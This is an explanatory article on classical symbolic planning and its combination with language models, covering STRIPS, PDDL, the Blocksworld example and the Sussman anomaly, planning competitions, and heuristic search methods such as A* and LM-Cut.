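# Combining language models with symbolic planners

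## What is a planning problem?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting situation to a goal. Somebody writes a formal description of which facts hold at the start, what each action requires and changes, and which facts should hold at the end, and a symbolic planner searches for a sequence that works. Some planners can also prove that no shorter sequence exists. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take a problem in ordinary English, but for years they failed at even simple planning tasks. So researchers combined the two, often using the model to handle the language and the planner to search for a plan.

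The case for that division of labour has weakened. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the best language models they tested matched or outperformed strong planners on competition tasks where any working plan counts. They judged that planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. Whether a model needs a planner therefore depends partly on what kind of plan is required, and specifying that takes some definitions.

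### States, actions and goals

In classical planning, every action has only one possible outcome, the whole state of the world is visible, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. *Planning 1*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, adds that actions are indivisible and never overlap. Real planning systems can relax many of these assumptions.

The usual toy problem is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. Each block can have only one other block directly on top of it, and the table has room for all of them. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that the problem has little direct practical significance, but note that it has been by far the most common example in the planning literature since the 1960s. They defend it on the grounds that artificial domains supply clean problems, on which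 researchers can prove theorems and run systematic experiments.

The example from here on has three blocks, A, B and C. C is on A, and B is on the table beside them. The goal is to stack A on B and B on C.

```
start          goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
```

A **state** is the set of all facts that are true at one moment. The starting state here has six facts: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, C is clear (nothing is on top of it), B is clear, and the hand is empty. Any fact missing from the set is false, so A is not clear. A **goal** is a set of facts that must be true at the end. It need not describe the whole state, and the goal here does not specify where C should be.

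An **action** consists of **preconditions**, the facts that must be true before it can happen; **add effects**, the facts it makes true; and **delete effects**, the facts it makes false. This way of describing actions comes from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which presents a planner of the same name built for robot research at the Stanford Research Institute. In one of the paper's examples, a robot pushes a box from one place to another. The robot and the box must both be at the first place; the action deletes those two facts and adds the facts that both are at the second.

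Blocksworld has four actions. Here x and y stand for any two blocks.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty |
| put-down x | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| stack x y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

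If s is the current state and a is an action whose preconditions all belong to s, the new state s′ is the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added facts:

s′ = (s ∖ delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

In the starting state, all three preconditions of "unstack C A" hold. The action deletes three facts (C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty) and adds two (the hand is holding C, A is clear). The new state has five facts, including that B is on the table. Facts that an action neither adds nor deletes stay as they were. The order of deleting and adding matters only when a fact is on both lists, which never happens in Blocksworld. Such a fact ends up true.

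A **plan** is a sequence of actions. It is **valid** if each action's preconditions hold in the state that the previous actions have produced, and every goal fact holds in the last state.

### The same problem in PDDL

Planners read problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first international planning competition in 1998. A PDDL description has two parts, normally in separate files. The **domain** lists the kinds of fact, called predicates, and the actions. The **task**, also called the problem, lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, so one Blocksworld domain works for any number of Blocksworld tasks.

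The unstack action might look like this in a domain file. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which the planner replaces with specific blocks.

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top ?under)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (clear ?top)
                     (on ?top ?under))
  :effect (and (holding ?top) (clear ?under)
               (not (hand-empty)) (not (clear ?top))
               (not (on ?top ?under))))
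```

PDDL has no separate add and delete lists. A delete effect is simply an effect with "not" in front of it. The task file for the example is short:

```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
         (clear b) (clear c) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that predicates have no meaning of their own, which newcomers tend to miss. Nothing in the language connects "on" with one thing resting on another. A planner can use only which actions need the fact, which ones add or delete it, and where it is true at the start. If every name in the domain and problem files is replaced with a random string, a classical planner does exactly as well as before. A person would find the result nearly unreadable, and Corrêa and colleagues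 found that language models also do worse on tasks obfuscated this way.

### Six actions or ten

The obvious approach to a two-part goal, achieving one part and then the other, goes wrong in the example. The right-hand column below starts with "A on B" and then fixes the problem this causes.

| Step | Shortest plan | "A on B" first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C A | unstack C A |
| 2 | put-down C | put-down C |
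| 3 | pick-up B | pick-up A |
| 4 | stack B C | stack A B |
| 5 | pick-up A | unstack A B |
| 6 | stack A B | put-down A |
| 7 | | pick-up B |
| 8 | | stack B C |
| 9 | | pick-up A |
| 10 | | stack A B |

After step 4 of the longer plan, A is on B, as the goal requires. But B must also go onto C, and the hand cannot lift B with A on top of it. Steps 5 and 6 therefore undo steps 3 and 4, and the plan continues as it should have after step 2. Starting with "B on C" is worse, because C is still on A and A ends up under two blocks.

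Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. The shortest plan has to interleave the two goals, clearing A for one and then turning to the other. The original STRIPS program could not find such plans, as Bundy and Zimmer point out in *Tutorial 4*, a set of course notes, but later planners can.

Six actions is the minimum because all three blocks must move, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. C must come off A because the goal requires A to be on B and B to be on C. B must move from the table onto C, and A from the table onto B.

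The two plans illustrate three different abilities that are often all called "planning". Knowing the steps means being able to tell which actions are possible in a given state and what each would change. Someone who proposes to begin with "pick-up A" does not know the steps, because C is on top of A. Finding a valid plan means chaining steps until the goal holds. The first four actions in the right-hand column are all legal, but they are not a valid plan because they leave B on the table. The full ten-action sequence is a valid plan, but it does not meet the third standard, which is to find a shortest plan. Checking its steps one by one would not reveal this, because each is legal when it is taken. To know that a plan is shortest, one has to rule out every shorter plan.

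### How fast the possibilities grow

Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 ways: six single towers, six pairs with the third block alongside, and one arrangement with every block on the table. (This leaves out the states in which the hand is holding a block.) For n blocks the count is

Σ (n! / k!) × C(n−1, k−1), summed over k = 1 to n,

where k is the number of towers and C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose k−1 things from n−1. To see why, line the blocks up in any of n! orders and cut the line at k−1 of its n−1 gaps, which yields k towers; then divide by k!, because it makes no difference which tower stands where on the table. The encyclopedia of integer sequences lists the results in OEIS's *A000262 Number of "sets of lists*. Five blocks have 501 arrangements, ten have 58,941,091, and nineteen have more than 13 billion billion. Corrêa and colleagues set their models and planners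 Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks.

A planner that tried everything would soon run out of time or memory with numbers this large. But a large space does not by itself make a problem hard. Gupta and Nau (1992) note in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that one can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes no search and needs at most two moves per block, which is four of the actions used here. It gives the shortest plan in the three-block example, but in other problems its plans can be much longer than necessary. If the start is a tower of ten blocks and the goal is the same tower with its top block on the table beside it, two actions are enough, but this method uses 34 to take the whole tower apart and rebuild it without the top block. A better method from the same paper leaves blocks alone once they are where they should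 be, and its plans are never more than twice as long as the shortest.

Getting from there to the shortest length is hard. Gupta and Nau proved that finding an optimal Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that a method guaranteed to be fast on every case would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody knows one. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlock, rather than from the kind of interference seen in the Sussman anomaly, which their simple recipe handles without trouble. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go straight to its destination because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go to the table first. It makes little difference which one moves if this is the only deadlock, but when many deadlocks overlap, moving the right block may resolve several at once, and it is hard to work out the fewest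 detours that will resolve them all.

NP-hardness describes how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, so programs can still do well in practice. Slaney and Thiébaux present a program written specifically for Blocksworld that can find optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks. Some general-purpose planners can also prove that a plan is the shortest possible.

### What counts as success

An **optimal** plan is a valid plan with the lowest total cost. When every action costs the same, as in Blocksworld, this is a shortest plan. PDDL also lets a domain's writer give actions different costs, such as the length of each road a traveller might take. In **satisficing** planning, any valid plan is enough, so the six-action and ten-action plans each count as one solved task. Corrêa and colleagues tested models this way because they considered it the natural setting for systems that don't guarantee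 optimal plans. Their main score was **coverage**, the number of tasks for which a system found a valid plan.

The terms "valid" and "optimal" describe plans, while "sound" and "complete" describe planning methods. A **sound** method returns only valid plans, and a **complete** method finds a plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never returns anything is sound. A method can be complete and still find no plan for a goal such as "A on B and B on A", because none exists.

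A **validator** is a program that checks a plan. It takes the domain, the task and the proposed plan, and works through the actions in order from the initial state. It tests each action's preconditions before applying the STRIPS update, and it tests the goal at the end. The standard validator is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which checked the several thousand plans that competitors produced for the third international planning competition. VAL can also report what is wrong with a flawed plan and suggest a repair. A validator would accept every step of the four-action fragment above but reject the plan, because B is not on C at the end. It would accept the ten-action plan, because it tests only whether a plan is valid, not whether a shorter one exists.

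Validators have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found invalid plans that VAL accepted and correct plans that made it crash. They wrote their own validator and proved with a theorem prover that it follows the definition of a valid plan exactly. This is feasible because the definition is short, at about 50 lines in their formal statement.

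### Where a language model comes in

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by making these predictions one after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out long working, called its **reasoning trace**, before it answers. In a Blocksworld task, the trace may contain a strategy, a step-by-step record of where the blocks are, false starts and corrections. Corrêa and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended up using the strategy of putting every block on the table first.

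Producing text this way does not guarantee that a model's plans are sound or that the model is complete. Running every plan through a validator and discarding those that fail makes the combination as sound as the validator. This does not make it complete, because checking cannot produce a plan that the model did not generate.

Researchers have given language models four roles in planning:

- The model can write the plan itself, with no outside program involved in finding it, which is direct planning.
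- It can translate the problem into PDDL or another formal language and leave the search to a solver, an arrangement known as translate-and-solve, in which the model is the "formalizer" of surveys such as *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025).
- It can propose plans to a checker that accepts or rejects them, and *LeanPlan* (2026) maintains that even the plans of recent frontier models still need such outside validation.
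- Or it can write a planning program that handles every task in a domain, ideally with a proof that it does so, which is the aim of *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026).

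## How did symbolic planning develop from STRIPS to PDDL?

STRIPS grew out of a late-1960s project at the Stanford Research Institute to build Shakey, a robot that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes around. To work out what Shakey should do, the team first tried treating planning as a kind of mathematical proof.

### Plans as proofs

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) described a robot's world as axioms in formal logic. A theorem prover called QA3 then searched for a proof, from those axioms, that some state existed in which the goal was true.

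Suppose an object is at place b, and the robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. Lightly simplified, Green's axioms for this are as follows, where s1 is the starting state and s is any state:

```
1. at(object, b, s1)
2. at(object, b, s) → at(object, c, push(object, b, c, s))
3. at(object, c, s) → at(object, d, push(object, c, d, s))
```

The expression push(object, b, c, s) stands for the state that results from pushing the object from b to c in state s. To find out whether the object can get to d, QA3 assumes that no state has the object at d and derives a contradiction. Along the way it keeps a record of the state that leads to the contradiction:

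```
push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s1))
```

Read from the inside out, that state is a plan: push the object from b to c, then from c to d.

The method was very general. Green applied it to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and to writing small computer programs. It could also handle actions with uncertain results by producing a branching plan, which classical planning does not allow.

The **frame problem** is that, in principle, every action needs an axiom for every kind of fact it does not affect. For example, none of the three axioms covers what happens to a second object when the robot pushes the first. A person assumes that the second object stays put, but a theorem prover can use only what follows from its axioms, so somebody has to add one for this.

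Once the axioms are written, the prover still has to apply them. In the six-action plan for the three blocks, the fourth action puts B on C. To show that B is still there at the end, the prover must show that picking up A leaves B on C, and then that stacking A on B does too. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, considered it a major disadvantage of Green's approach that the system had to re-establish all the unchanged facts, including irrelevant ones, after every change of state. In a technical note from the same year, Fikes and Nilsson also judged Green's system grossly inefficient because it used one search both to choose actions and to work out what was true in each state.

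### The STRIPS assumption

STRIPS avoids the frame problem by adopting the convention that an action changes only the facts on its add and delete lists, so nobody has to state or prove that other facts stay the same. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that they arrived at this out of frustration. They wanted a planner that worked but could not see how to describe unchanged facts properly in logic, so they turned to representations they called "ad hoc".

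The original program still used QA3, but only to answer questions about a single state. Its search went roughly like this:

1. Try to prove the goal from the facts in the current state.
2. If the proof fails, look at the unfinished part to see which facts are missing.
3. Find an action with a missing fact on its add list.
4. Make that action's preconditions the new goal. Once they hold, apply the action and return to the original goal.

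Steps 2 and 3 follow the General Problem Solver, an earlier program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that repeatedly searched for an action to reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal. Fikes and Nilsson point out a weakness in step 3, which ignores delete lists. An action can supply the missing fact while deleting another that the proof relied on.

Later planners dropped this search but kept the action descriptions, because the lists define what a correct plan is without fixing how to find one. The descriptions did need simplifying, since a state in the original STRIPS could contain any logical formula, including facts derived from other facts. If the program had inferred from two boxes' positions that they were next to each other, moving one box had to remove that conclusion too. Restricting states to plain facts like "C is on A" avoids this complication. Fikes and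 Nilsson concede that their original answer to the frame problem was "vague and flawed", and that it took many years for anyone to give it a satisfactory formal meaning.

Shakey did not satisfy the assumptions of classical planning. Its actions often had results that the planner had not predicted, so STRIPS came with a second program to monitor execution. For each point in the plan, this program computed which facts the remaining steps depended on. If those facts held, the robot could carry on even when other things had gone wrong. If they did not, the program first looked for a part of the plan worth repeating, and turned to a new plan only if it found none.

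### Goals that interfere

In the early 1970s Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student at MIT, discussed a three-block problem now called the Sussman anomaly. His program HACKER worked on one goal at a time, then fixed the resulting errors in its plan.

In Blocksworld this only wastes some actions, because the hand can always undo what it has done. In other domains, some actions can't be undone. Suppose a computer has to swap the contents of two memory registers, and its only action is to copy one register over another. Copying the second into the first achieves half the goal but destroys the only copy of the first value. The solution is to save that value in a spare register beforehand, a step that does not help achieve the first half of the goal.

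Partial-order planning, which Earl Sacerdoti, another member of the Shakey team, pioneered in his 1975 program NOAH, tackles interference by delaying decisions about order. The planner collects the actions it needs and puts one before another only when there is a reason to. For the three blocks, it needs to lift and set down each block once, and the action descriptions then supply the order:

- "Stack B C" deletes the fact that C is clear, which "unstack C A" needs. So C has to come off A before B goes onto C.
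- "Stack A B" deletes the fact that B is clear, which "pick-up B" needs. So the hand has to pick up B before A goes onto B.
- Every lift needs an empty hand, so the hand must set each block down before it lifts the next.

Together these constraints order the moves as C, then B, then A, which gives the six-action plan. If the goal also required moving an unrelated block D to the table, the planner could leave open whether that happened before, between or after the other moves. Unlike STRIPS, this method checks delete lists during the search to find conflicts.

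### Actions whose effects depend on the situation

A STRIPS action always adds and deletes the same facts, which makes it awkward to model actions like moving a briefcase, where whatever is inside moves too. Plain STRIPS can express this with a separate action for every possible combination of contents, which means 1,024 actions for ten objects, or with bookkeeping steps that move the contents one by one.

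Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from 1987, added **conditional effects**, so that a single "move briefcase" action can also move every object that is in the briefcase. In Pednault's example, a dictionary and a briefcase containing a paycheck are at home. The goal is to get the briefcase and the dictionary to work and leave the paycheck at home. A planner has to work out that the paycheck must come out before the briefcase leaves, even though "move briefcase" has no precondition about paychecks. UCPOP, a partial-order planner from the University of Washington, could handle much of ADL, and its manual later became the starting point for PDDL.

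### Planning graphs and logical formulas

In the 1990s two new methods changed how planners searched. One was Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst's Graphplan (1995), which builds a chart, layer by layer, of what could be true after one step, two steps and so on, and marks combinations that cannot occur. In the three-block problem, two actions are possible at the start, "unstack C A" and "pick-up B". Both require an empty hand and leave it full, so Graphplan records that the hand cannot be holding both C and B after one step. It extends the chart until all the goal facts appear in the same layer with no conflict marked between them, then searches backwards for a plan. If it finds none, it adds another layer.

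Graphplan returns a plan with the fewest time steps, and actions that do not interfere can share a step. Blocksworld has only one hand, so a plan has as many actions as steps. When several trucks make deliveries at once, a plan with the fewest steps may contain more actions than necessary.

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman had proposed the other method in 1992. It turns the planning problem into a logical formula and gives it to a **SAT solver**, a program that looks for a way to make the formula true. For a chosen plan length, the formula has a true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment and for each action at each step. The three-block problem has 16 possible facts and 18 possible actions, so a six-step plan needs 16 × 7 + 18 × 6 = 220 variables. The formula is true only if the starting facts hold at the first moment, the goal facts hold at the last, only one action happens at each step,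 and every action obeys its description.

The formula must also prevent facts from changing for no reason, which is the frame problem again. Kautz and Selman's later work handled this by requiring, for each fact, that if it changes, one of the actions able to change it must have happened. This is more compact than writing an axiom for every pair of action and unaffected fact. In the example, the solver can satisfy the formula for six steps but not those for one to five, which proves that no shorter plan exists.

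### A common language

By the late 1990s, there were several rival approaches to planning but no common notation for comparing them. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale designed PDDL for the first International Planning Competition, held in 1998. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), lists the language's main aims as sharing problems and allowing meaningful comparison of planners.

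The committee wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts and actions exist and what the actions do. They deliberately left out **advice**, hints about which action to use for which goal. Most planners of the time needed advice, and Ghallab and colleagues expected that almost all planners would have to extend the notation in their own ways. They suggested a format that would let other planners safely ignore these extensions. In the briefcase domain, a hint might be to consider moving the briefcase when the goal is to get an object to a place, but not when the goal is only to remove it from where it is.

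This neutrality is important in a competition because if the problem file contains advice, a good result may be due to the person who wrote the file. Advice hidden inside the planner raises the same concern. For example, an entry to the 2008 competition from the SGPlan family turned out to rely on knowledge about specific domains.

The committee did not expect many planners to support the whole language, so each domain declares which features it uses, and a planner can skip domains it cannot handle. Later versions changed the set of features considerably, as the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers* records.

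| Year | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Subset of the original | Drops features that the first competition had not used, such as actions built out of smaller actions |
| 2002 | PDDL 2.1 | Numbers, such as fuel levels; actions that take time and can overlap |
| 2004 | PDDL 2.2 | Facts computed from other facts; facts that change at fixed times whatever the agent does |
| 2006 | PDDL 3.0 | Constraints on the whole course of a plan; preferences, which a plan may violate at a cost in quality |
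| 2008 | PDDL 3.1 | Variables whose values are objects, such as a truck's current location |

Some researchers disagreed with this direction. PDDL 2.1 drew five published responses from other researchers, including McDermott. Planning with numbers and time also goes beyond classical planning. The Blocksworld files shown earlier use only the STRIPS part of PDDL.

### Twenty-eight years of competitions

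A common language lets researchers run old and new planners on the same problems. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) did this with 29 planners that had distinguished themselves between 1998 and 2023. They worried that planning research might not have made any real progress since 2008, because LAMA, a planner whose first version dates from that year, came fourth of 22 in one track of the 2023 competition and outperformed every entrant in another.

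They repaired old source code where necessary and ran every planner on the same modern processors, with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task, so faster computers cannot explain the differences. The tasks came from 42 domains, with sizes adjusted to keep the older domains challenging. Any valid plan counted, whatever its length. The table lists each planner that solved more tasks than all its predecessors. The last column is calculated from their totals.

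| Competition | Best planner so far | Tasks solved | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 | |
| 2000 | FF | 537 | 248 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 | 13 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 | 46 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 | 13 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 | 27 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 | 5 |

The big jump in 2000 came from FF, which guides its search with an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. No planner from the next three competitions in the study beat it. Every competition from 2008 on produced a new leader, and the best total rose by 48 percent over those 15 years, or about 21 tasks a year. Lequen and colleagues call this progress steady, but that seems generous for the most recent five-year stretch, when the best total rose by only 27 tasks. The last two leaders combine several planning methods, so some of the improvement probably comes from better combinations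 rather than new ideas about search.

The slowdown may mean less than it seems to, because the unsolved tasks are presumably the hardest and some recent planners aim for speed or short plans rather than coverage. DecStar, for instance, won the 2023 track for fast planning partly by leaving out a technique that would have helped it solve more tasks. New planners also have not overtaken old ones in every domain. System R, from 2000, solves all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solves more than 20.

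The competition returned in 2026, with events outside classical planning. The numeric tracks of the International Planning Competition used part of PDDL 2.1, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap* confirms that the organisers presented the results at that summer's planning conference, ICAPS. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition dealt with plans that depend on what several agents know and believe. Halim Djerroud's planner DEPTH took second place, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement by his French laboratory, LISV. The most recent classical tracks in ICAPS's list of competitions are from 2023.

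### Writing the model by hand

All of these planners need a complete description of the problem, which a person normally has to write. Green reported in 1969 that one of the first difficulties for users of his theorem prover was representing their problems in logic. ICAPS lists five competitions between 2005 and 2016 on knowledge engineering, the work of building such descriptions. In 2024, Gregor Behnke and Pascal Bercher argued for a competition track on learning domains in a paper listed by ICAPS's *Workshop on the International Planning Competition (WIPC 2024)*.

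Even experts make mistakes in PDDL. The first example in the manual, the briefcase domain, declares "in" as a relation between two things, but its actions use "in" with only one. This mismatch breaks the manual's own rules, and software can detect it easily.

A mistake in the content is harder to catch. Suppose someone writing a Blocksworld domain forgets to specify that stacking one block on another makes the lower one no longer clear. The file is still valid PDDL, so a planner can read it, but it may return a plan that puts two blocks directly on top of the same one. VAL will accept that plan because it checks plans against the same faulty domain.

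## How does a classical planner find a plan and prove it shortest?

Most modern planners search forward from the starting state and use an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. With the right kind of estimate, the same search also proves that no shorter plan exists. Before searching, the planner has to turn the domain's general actions into specific ones.

### Grounding

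**Grounding** replaces the variables in each action with the task's objects, in every combination. With three blocks, "unstack ?top ?under" becomes six actions, such as "unstack C A", and the four Blocksworld actions together become 18. For n blocks, the total is 2n². Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477 blocks, which gives 455,058 actions.

The number of possible actions in Blocksworld is manageable because no action has more than two variables. In a task with 1,000 objects, an action with five variables could have up to 1,000⁵ versions, or a million billion. Planners reduce the number by leaving out actions that can never happen. If trucks can drive only on roads, and no action builds roads, the planner creates a "drive" action only for places with a road between them.

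### Searching forward

To **expand** a state, the planner applies every action whose preconditions hold there and generates the resulting states. The starting state of the three-block task has two successors, one with C in the hand and one with B in the hand. The planner keeps an **open list** of states it has generated but not yet expanded, and it records how it reached each one. When it reaches a goal state, it follows these records back to the starting state to recover the plan.

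The three-block task has only 22 reachable states, 13 with an empty hand and nine with a block in the hand. Because the planner detects repeated states, it would never return the earlier ten-action plan, which includes a four-step detour that ends in the state where it began.

Breadth-first search expands all the states one action from the start, then all those two actions away, and so on. It finds a shortest plan, but in this task it expands all 18 states within five actions of the start before it reaches the goal. Larger tasks have far too many states for this, so a planner needs a **heuristic**, an estimate of the distance from a state to the goal, to try promising states first.

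### Ignoring delete effects

A general-purpose planner has to derive its heuristic from the PDDL files alone. One way is the **delete relaxation**, which drops the delete effects of every action, so that a fact stays true once it has become true. The cost of solving this easier problem serves as the estimate for the real one. In the three-block example, five actions are enough:

1. unstack C A
2. pick-up A
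3. stack A B
4. pick-up B
5. stack B C

The hand can pick up A while it still holds C, because "hand empty" never becomes false. B stays clear even with A on top of it, so the hand can still pick it up. A real plan also has to put C down, for a total of six actions.

Every real plan also works in the relaxed task, which drops delete effects, so the lowest cost of any relaxed plan, written h⁺, is never more than the lowest cost of any real plan. A heuristic that never overestimates this real cost is called **admissible**.

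Computing h⁺ is NP-hard, so the planner FF uses a substitute that is faster to compute. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes the method. FF builds the layers of a Graphplan chart for the relaxed task, then works backwards from the goals, choosing an action for each fact it needs. Without delete effects no two actions conflict, so FF never has to undo a choice, and the calculation takes polynomial time.

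An earlier planner, HSP, instead estimated the number of actions needed for each goal separately and added the estimates. Hoffmann and Nebel give an example with two goals that each take one action, but both actions require the same precondition, which takes another action to achieve. HSP counts that shared action twice and estimates four actions, while FF correctly estimates three. But FF's relaxed plan is not always the shortest relaxed plan, so its estimate can still be too high. That is acceptable when any valid plan will do, but it means FF's estimate can't be used to prove that a plan is shortest.

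### Greedy search and A*

**Greedy best-first search** always expands the state with the lowest estimate, h. It ignores how many actions it took to reach that state, so it often finds a plan quickly but guarantees nothing about the plan's length.

**A\*** search, which dates from 1968, also counts the cost so far. It expands the state with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the cheapest known path from the start to that state. The table shows A* on the three-block task, with h⁺ as the heuristic and ties going to the state with the lower h.

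| Order | State | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Holding B; C on A | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B on C, C on A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Holding C; A and B on the table | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | All three on the table | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | Holding B; A and C on the table | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | B on C; A on the table | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | Holding A; B on C | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | Goal | 6 | 0 | 6 |

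In the second and third rows, A* follows a path that doesn't lead to a shortest plan. After picking up B first, the goal is seven actions away, but the estimate is four because in the relaxed problem B can go onto C and the hand can still take C off A afterwards. A* still expands only eight states before the goal, or nine if it breaks the one remaining tie differently, compared with 18 for breadth-first search.

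A* returns an optimal plan when its heuristic is admissible. To prove this, let C* be the cost of the cheapest plan, and suppose that A* is about to stop at a goal state that it reached at a higher cost, C.

1. Follow the cheapest plan from the start to the first state that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost. There must be one, because A* would already have stopped if it had expanded the goal state at the end of that plan.
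2. A* has expanded the state just before it at the lowest cost. So this state is on the open list, and its g is the true cost of getting there.
3. Its h does not overestimate the rest of the plan, so its f is at most C*.
4. The goal state has an h of zero, so its f is C, which is more than C*. A* would have expanded the other state first, which contradicts the assumption.

In the example, when A* selects the goal for expansion with f = 6, no state on the open list has a lower f, so none of them can lead to a plan with fewer than six actions. This proof requires A* to stop only when it selects a goal state for expansion. If it stopped as soon as it generated one, a state still on the open list might lead to a shorter plan.

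Checking admissibility directly would mean knowing the true cost from every state, which is what the planner is trying to avoid calculating. Two local conditions are enough:

- h(s) = 0 for every goal state s.
- h(s) ≤ cost(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from state s to state s′.

Under the second condition, no action can lower the estimate by more than its own cost. The estimate must fall to zero by the end of any plan, so it cannot start higher than the plan's total cost. The relaxed cost h⁺ meets both conditions. Adding a to the front of a relaxed plan from s′ gives a relaxed plan from s that costs only cost(a) more. *LeanPlan* uses the same two conditions to prove that heuristics written by a language model are admissible.

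An estimate of zero everywhere is also admissible, but it gives A* no guidance. Optimal planning needs estimates that are as high as possible without ever being too high.

### Landmarks and LM-Cut

A **landmark** is either a fact that must be true at some point in every plan or a set of actions of which every plan uses at least one. In *The LAMA Planner*, Richter and Westphal (2010) give the example of a box that has to go to another city, when only planes travel between cities and the first city has one airport. In every plan, the box must be at that airport at some point, so "box at the airport" is a landmark. If there are two planes, neither "box in plane 1" nor "box in plane 2" is a landmark, but "box in plane 1 or plane 2" is.

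In the three-block task, each of the five relaxed actions is a landmark. "Put-down C" is also a landmark, because C starts on A and has to end up on the table beneath the other two. Planners usually miss this kind of landmark. Testing for landmarks exactly is as hard as planning, so they test in the delete relaxation, where a plan can reach the goal without putting C down.

*Landmarks, Critical Paths and Abstractions* (Helmert and Domshlak, 2009) introduced **LM-Cut**, an admissible heuristic that adds up the costs of landmarks. One action can belong to several landmarks, but its cost counts only once in a plan that uses it. *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger's lecture slides for a University of Basel course, works through a small relaxed task, with actions named after colours, to show how LM-Cut handles this overlap.

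| Action | Needs | Adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | start | a, b | 4 |
| Green | start | a, c | 5 |
| Black | start | b, c | 3 |
| Red | b and c | d | 2 |
| Orange | a and d | goal | 0 |

LM-Cut begins each round by estimating the lowest cost of making each fact true, counting only the highest-cost precondition of each action. It then ignores each action's other preconditions. Next, it finds the facts from which the goal can be reached at zero cost. The actions that lead into this group from outside form a landmark, because every route to the goal must use at least one of them.

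1. Orange needs a and d, and d is more expensive. Only red adds d. LM-Cut adds red's cost of 2 to the estimate and makes red free.
2. Now a is more expensive. Blue and green add it, and the cheaper of the two costs 4. LM-Cut adds 4 and takes 4 off the cost of both, which leaves green at 1.
3. Now d is more expensive again, because red needs c. Green and black add c, at costs of 1 and 3. LM-Cut adds 1, after which the goal is free and the procedure stops.

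The estimate is 7, while the cheapest relaxed plan (blue, black, red, orange) costs 9. Green was in two landmarks, but LM-Cut counted 4 of its cost of 5 in one and the remaining 1 in the other.

The estimates are usually closer than this. Helmert and Domshlak compared them with h⁺ on competition tasks where they could calculate h⁺, and LM-Cut fell short by an average of 0.28. The rough cost from the start of each round, used alone as a heuristic, fell short by an average of 28. On one nine-block task, A* with LM-Cut expanded 13,162 states in 14 seconds, while A* with the rough cost expanded 3.8 million in 85 seconds. But LM-Cut takes much longer per state, so the search can take longer overall. On a task from a domain called Openstacks, A* took 19 seconds with the rough cost and 235 with LM-Cut, even though it expanded only a quarter as many states with LM-Cut.

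### Fast Downward, LAMA and Scorpion

Fast Downward won the 2004 competition's classical track for planners that don't have to find optimal plans. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2006) describes how the planner first translates the PDDL into a more compact form. In the three-block task, "C on A", "C on B", "C on the table" and "holding C" are four separate facts, but exactly one of them is true at any time. Fast Downward looks for groups like this and replaces each with a single variable, here the position of C, which has four possible values.

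This makes it easier to see which parts of a problem depend on which. In a delivery task, a parcel can move only if a truck is in the right place, but a truck can move without a parcel. The original Fast Downward based its heuristic on such dependencies. Later planners, including LAMA and Scorpion, build on its code.

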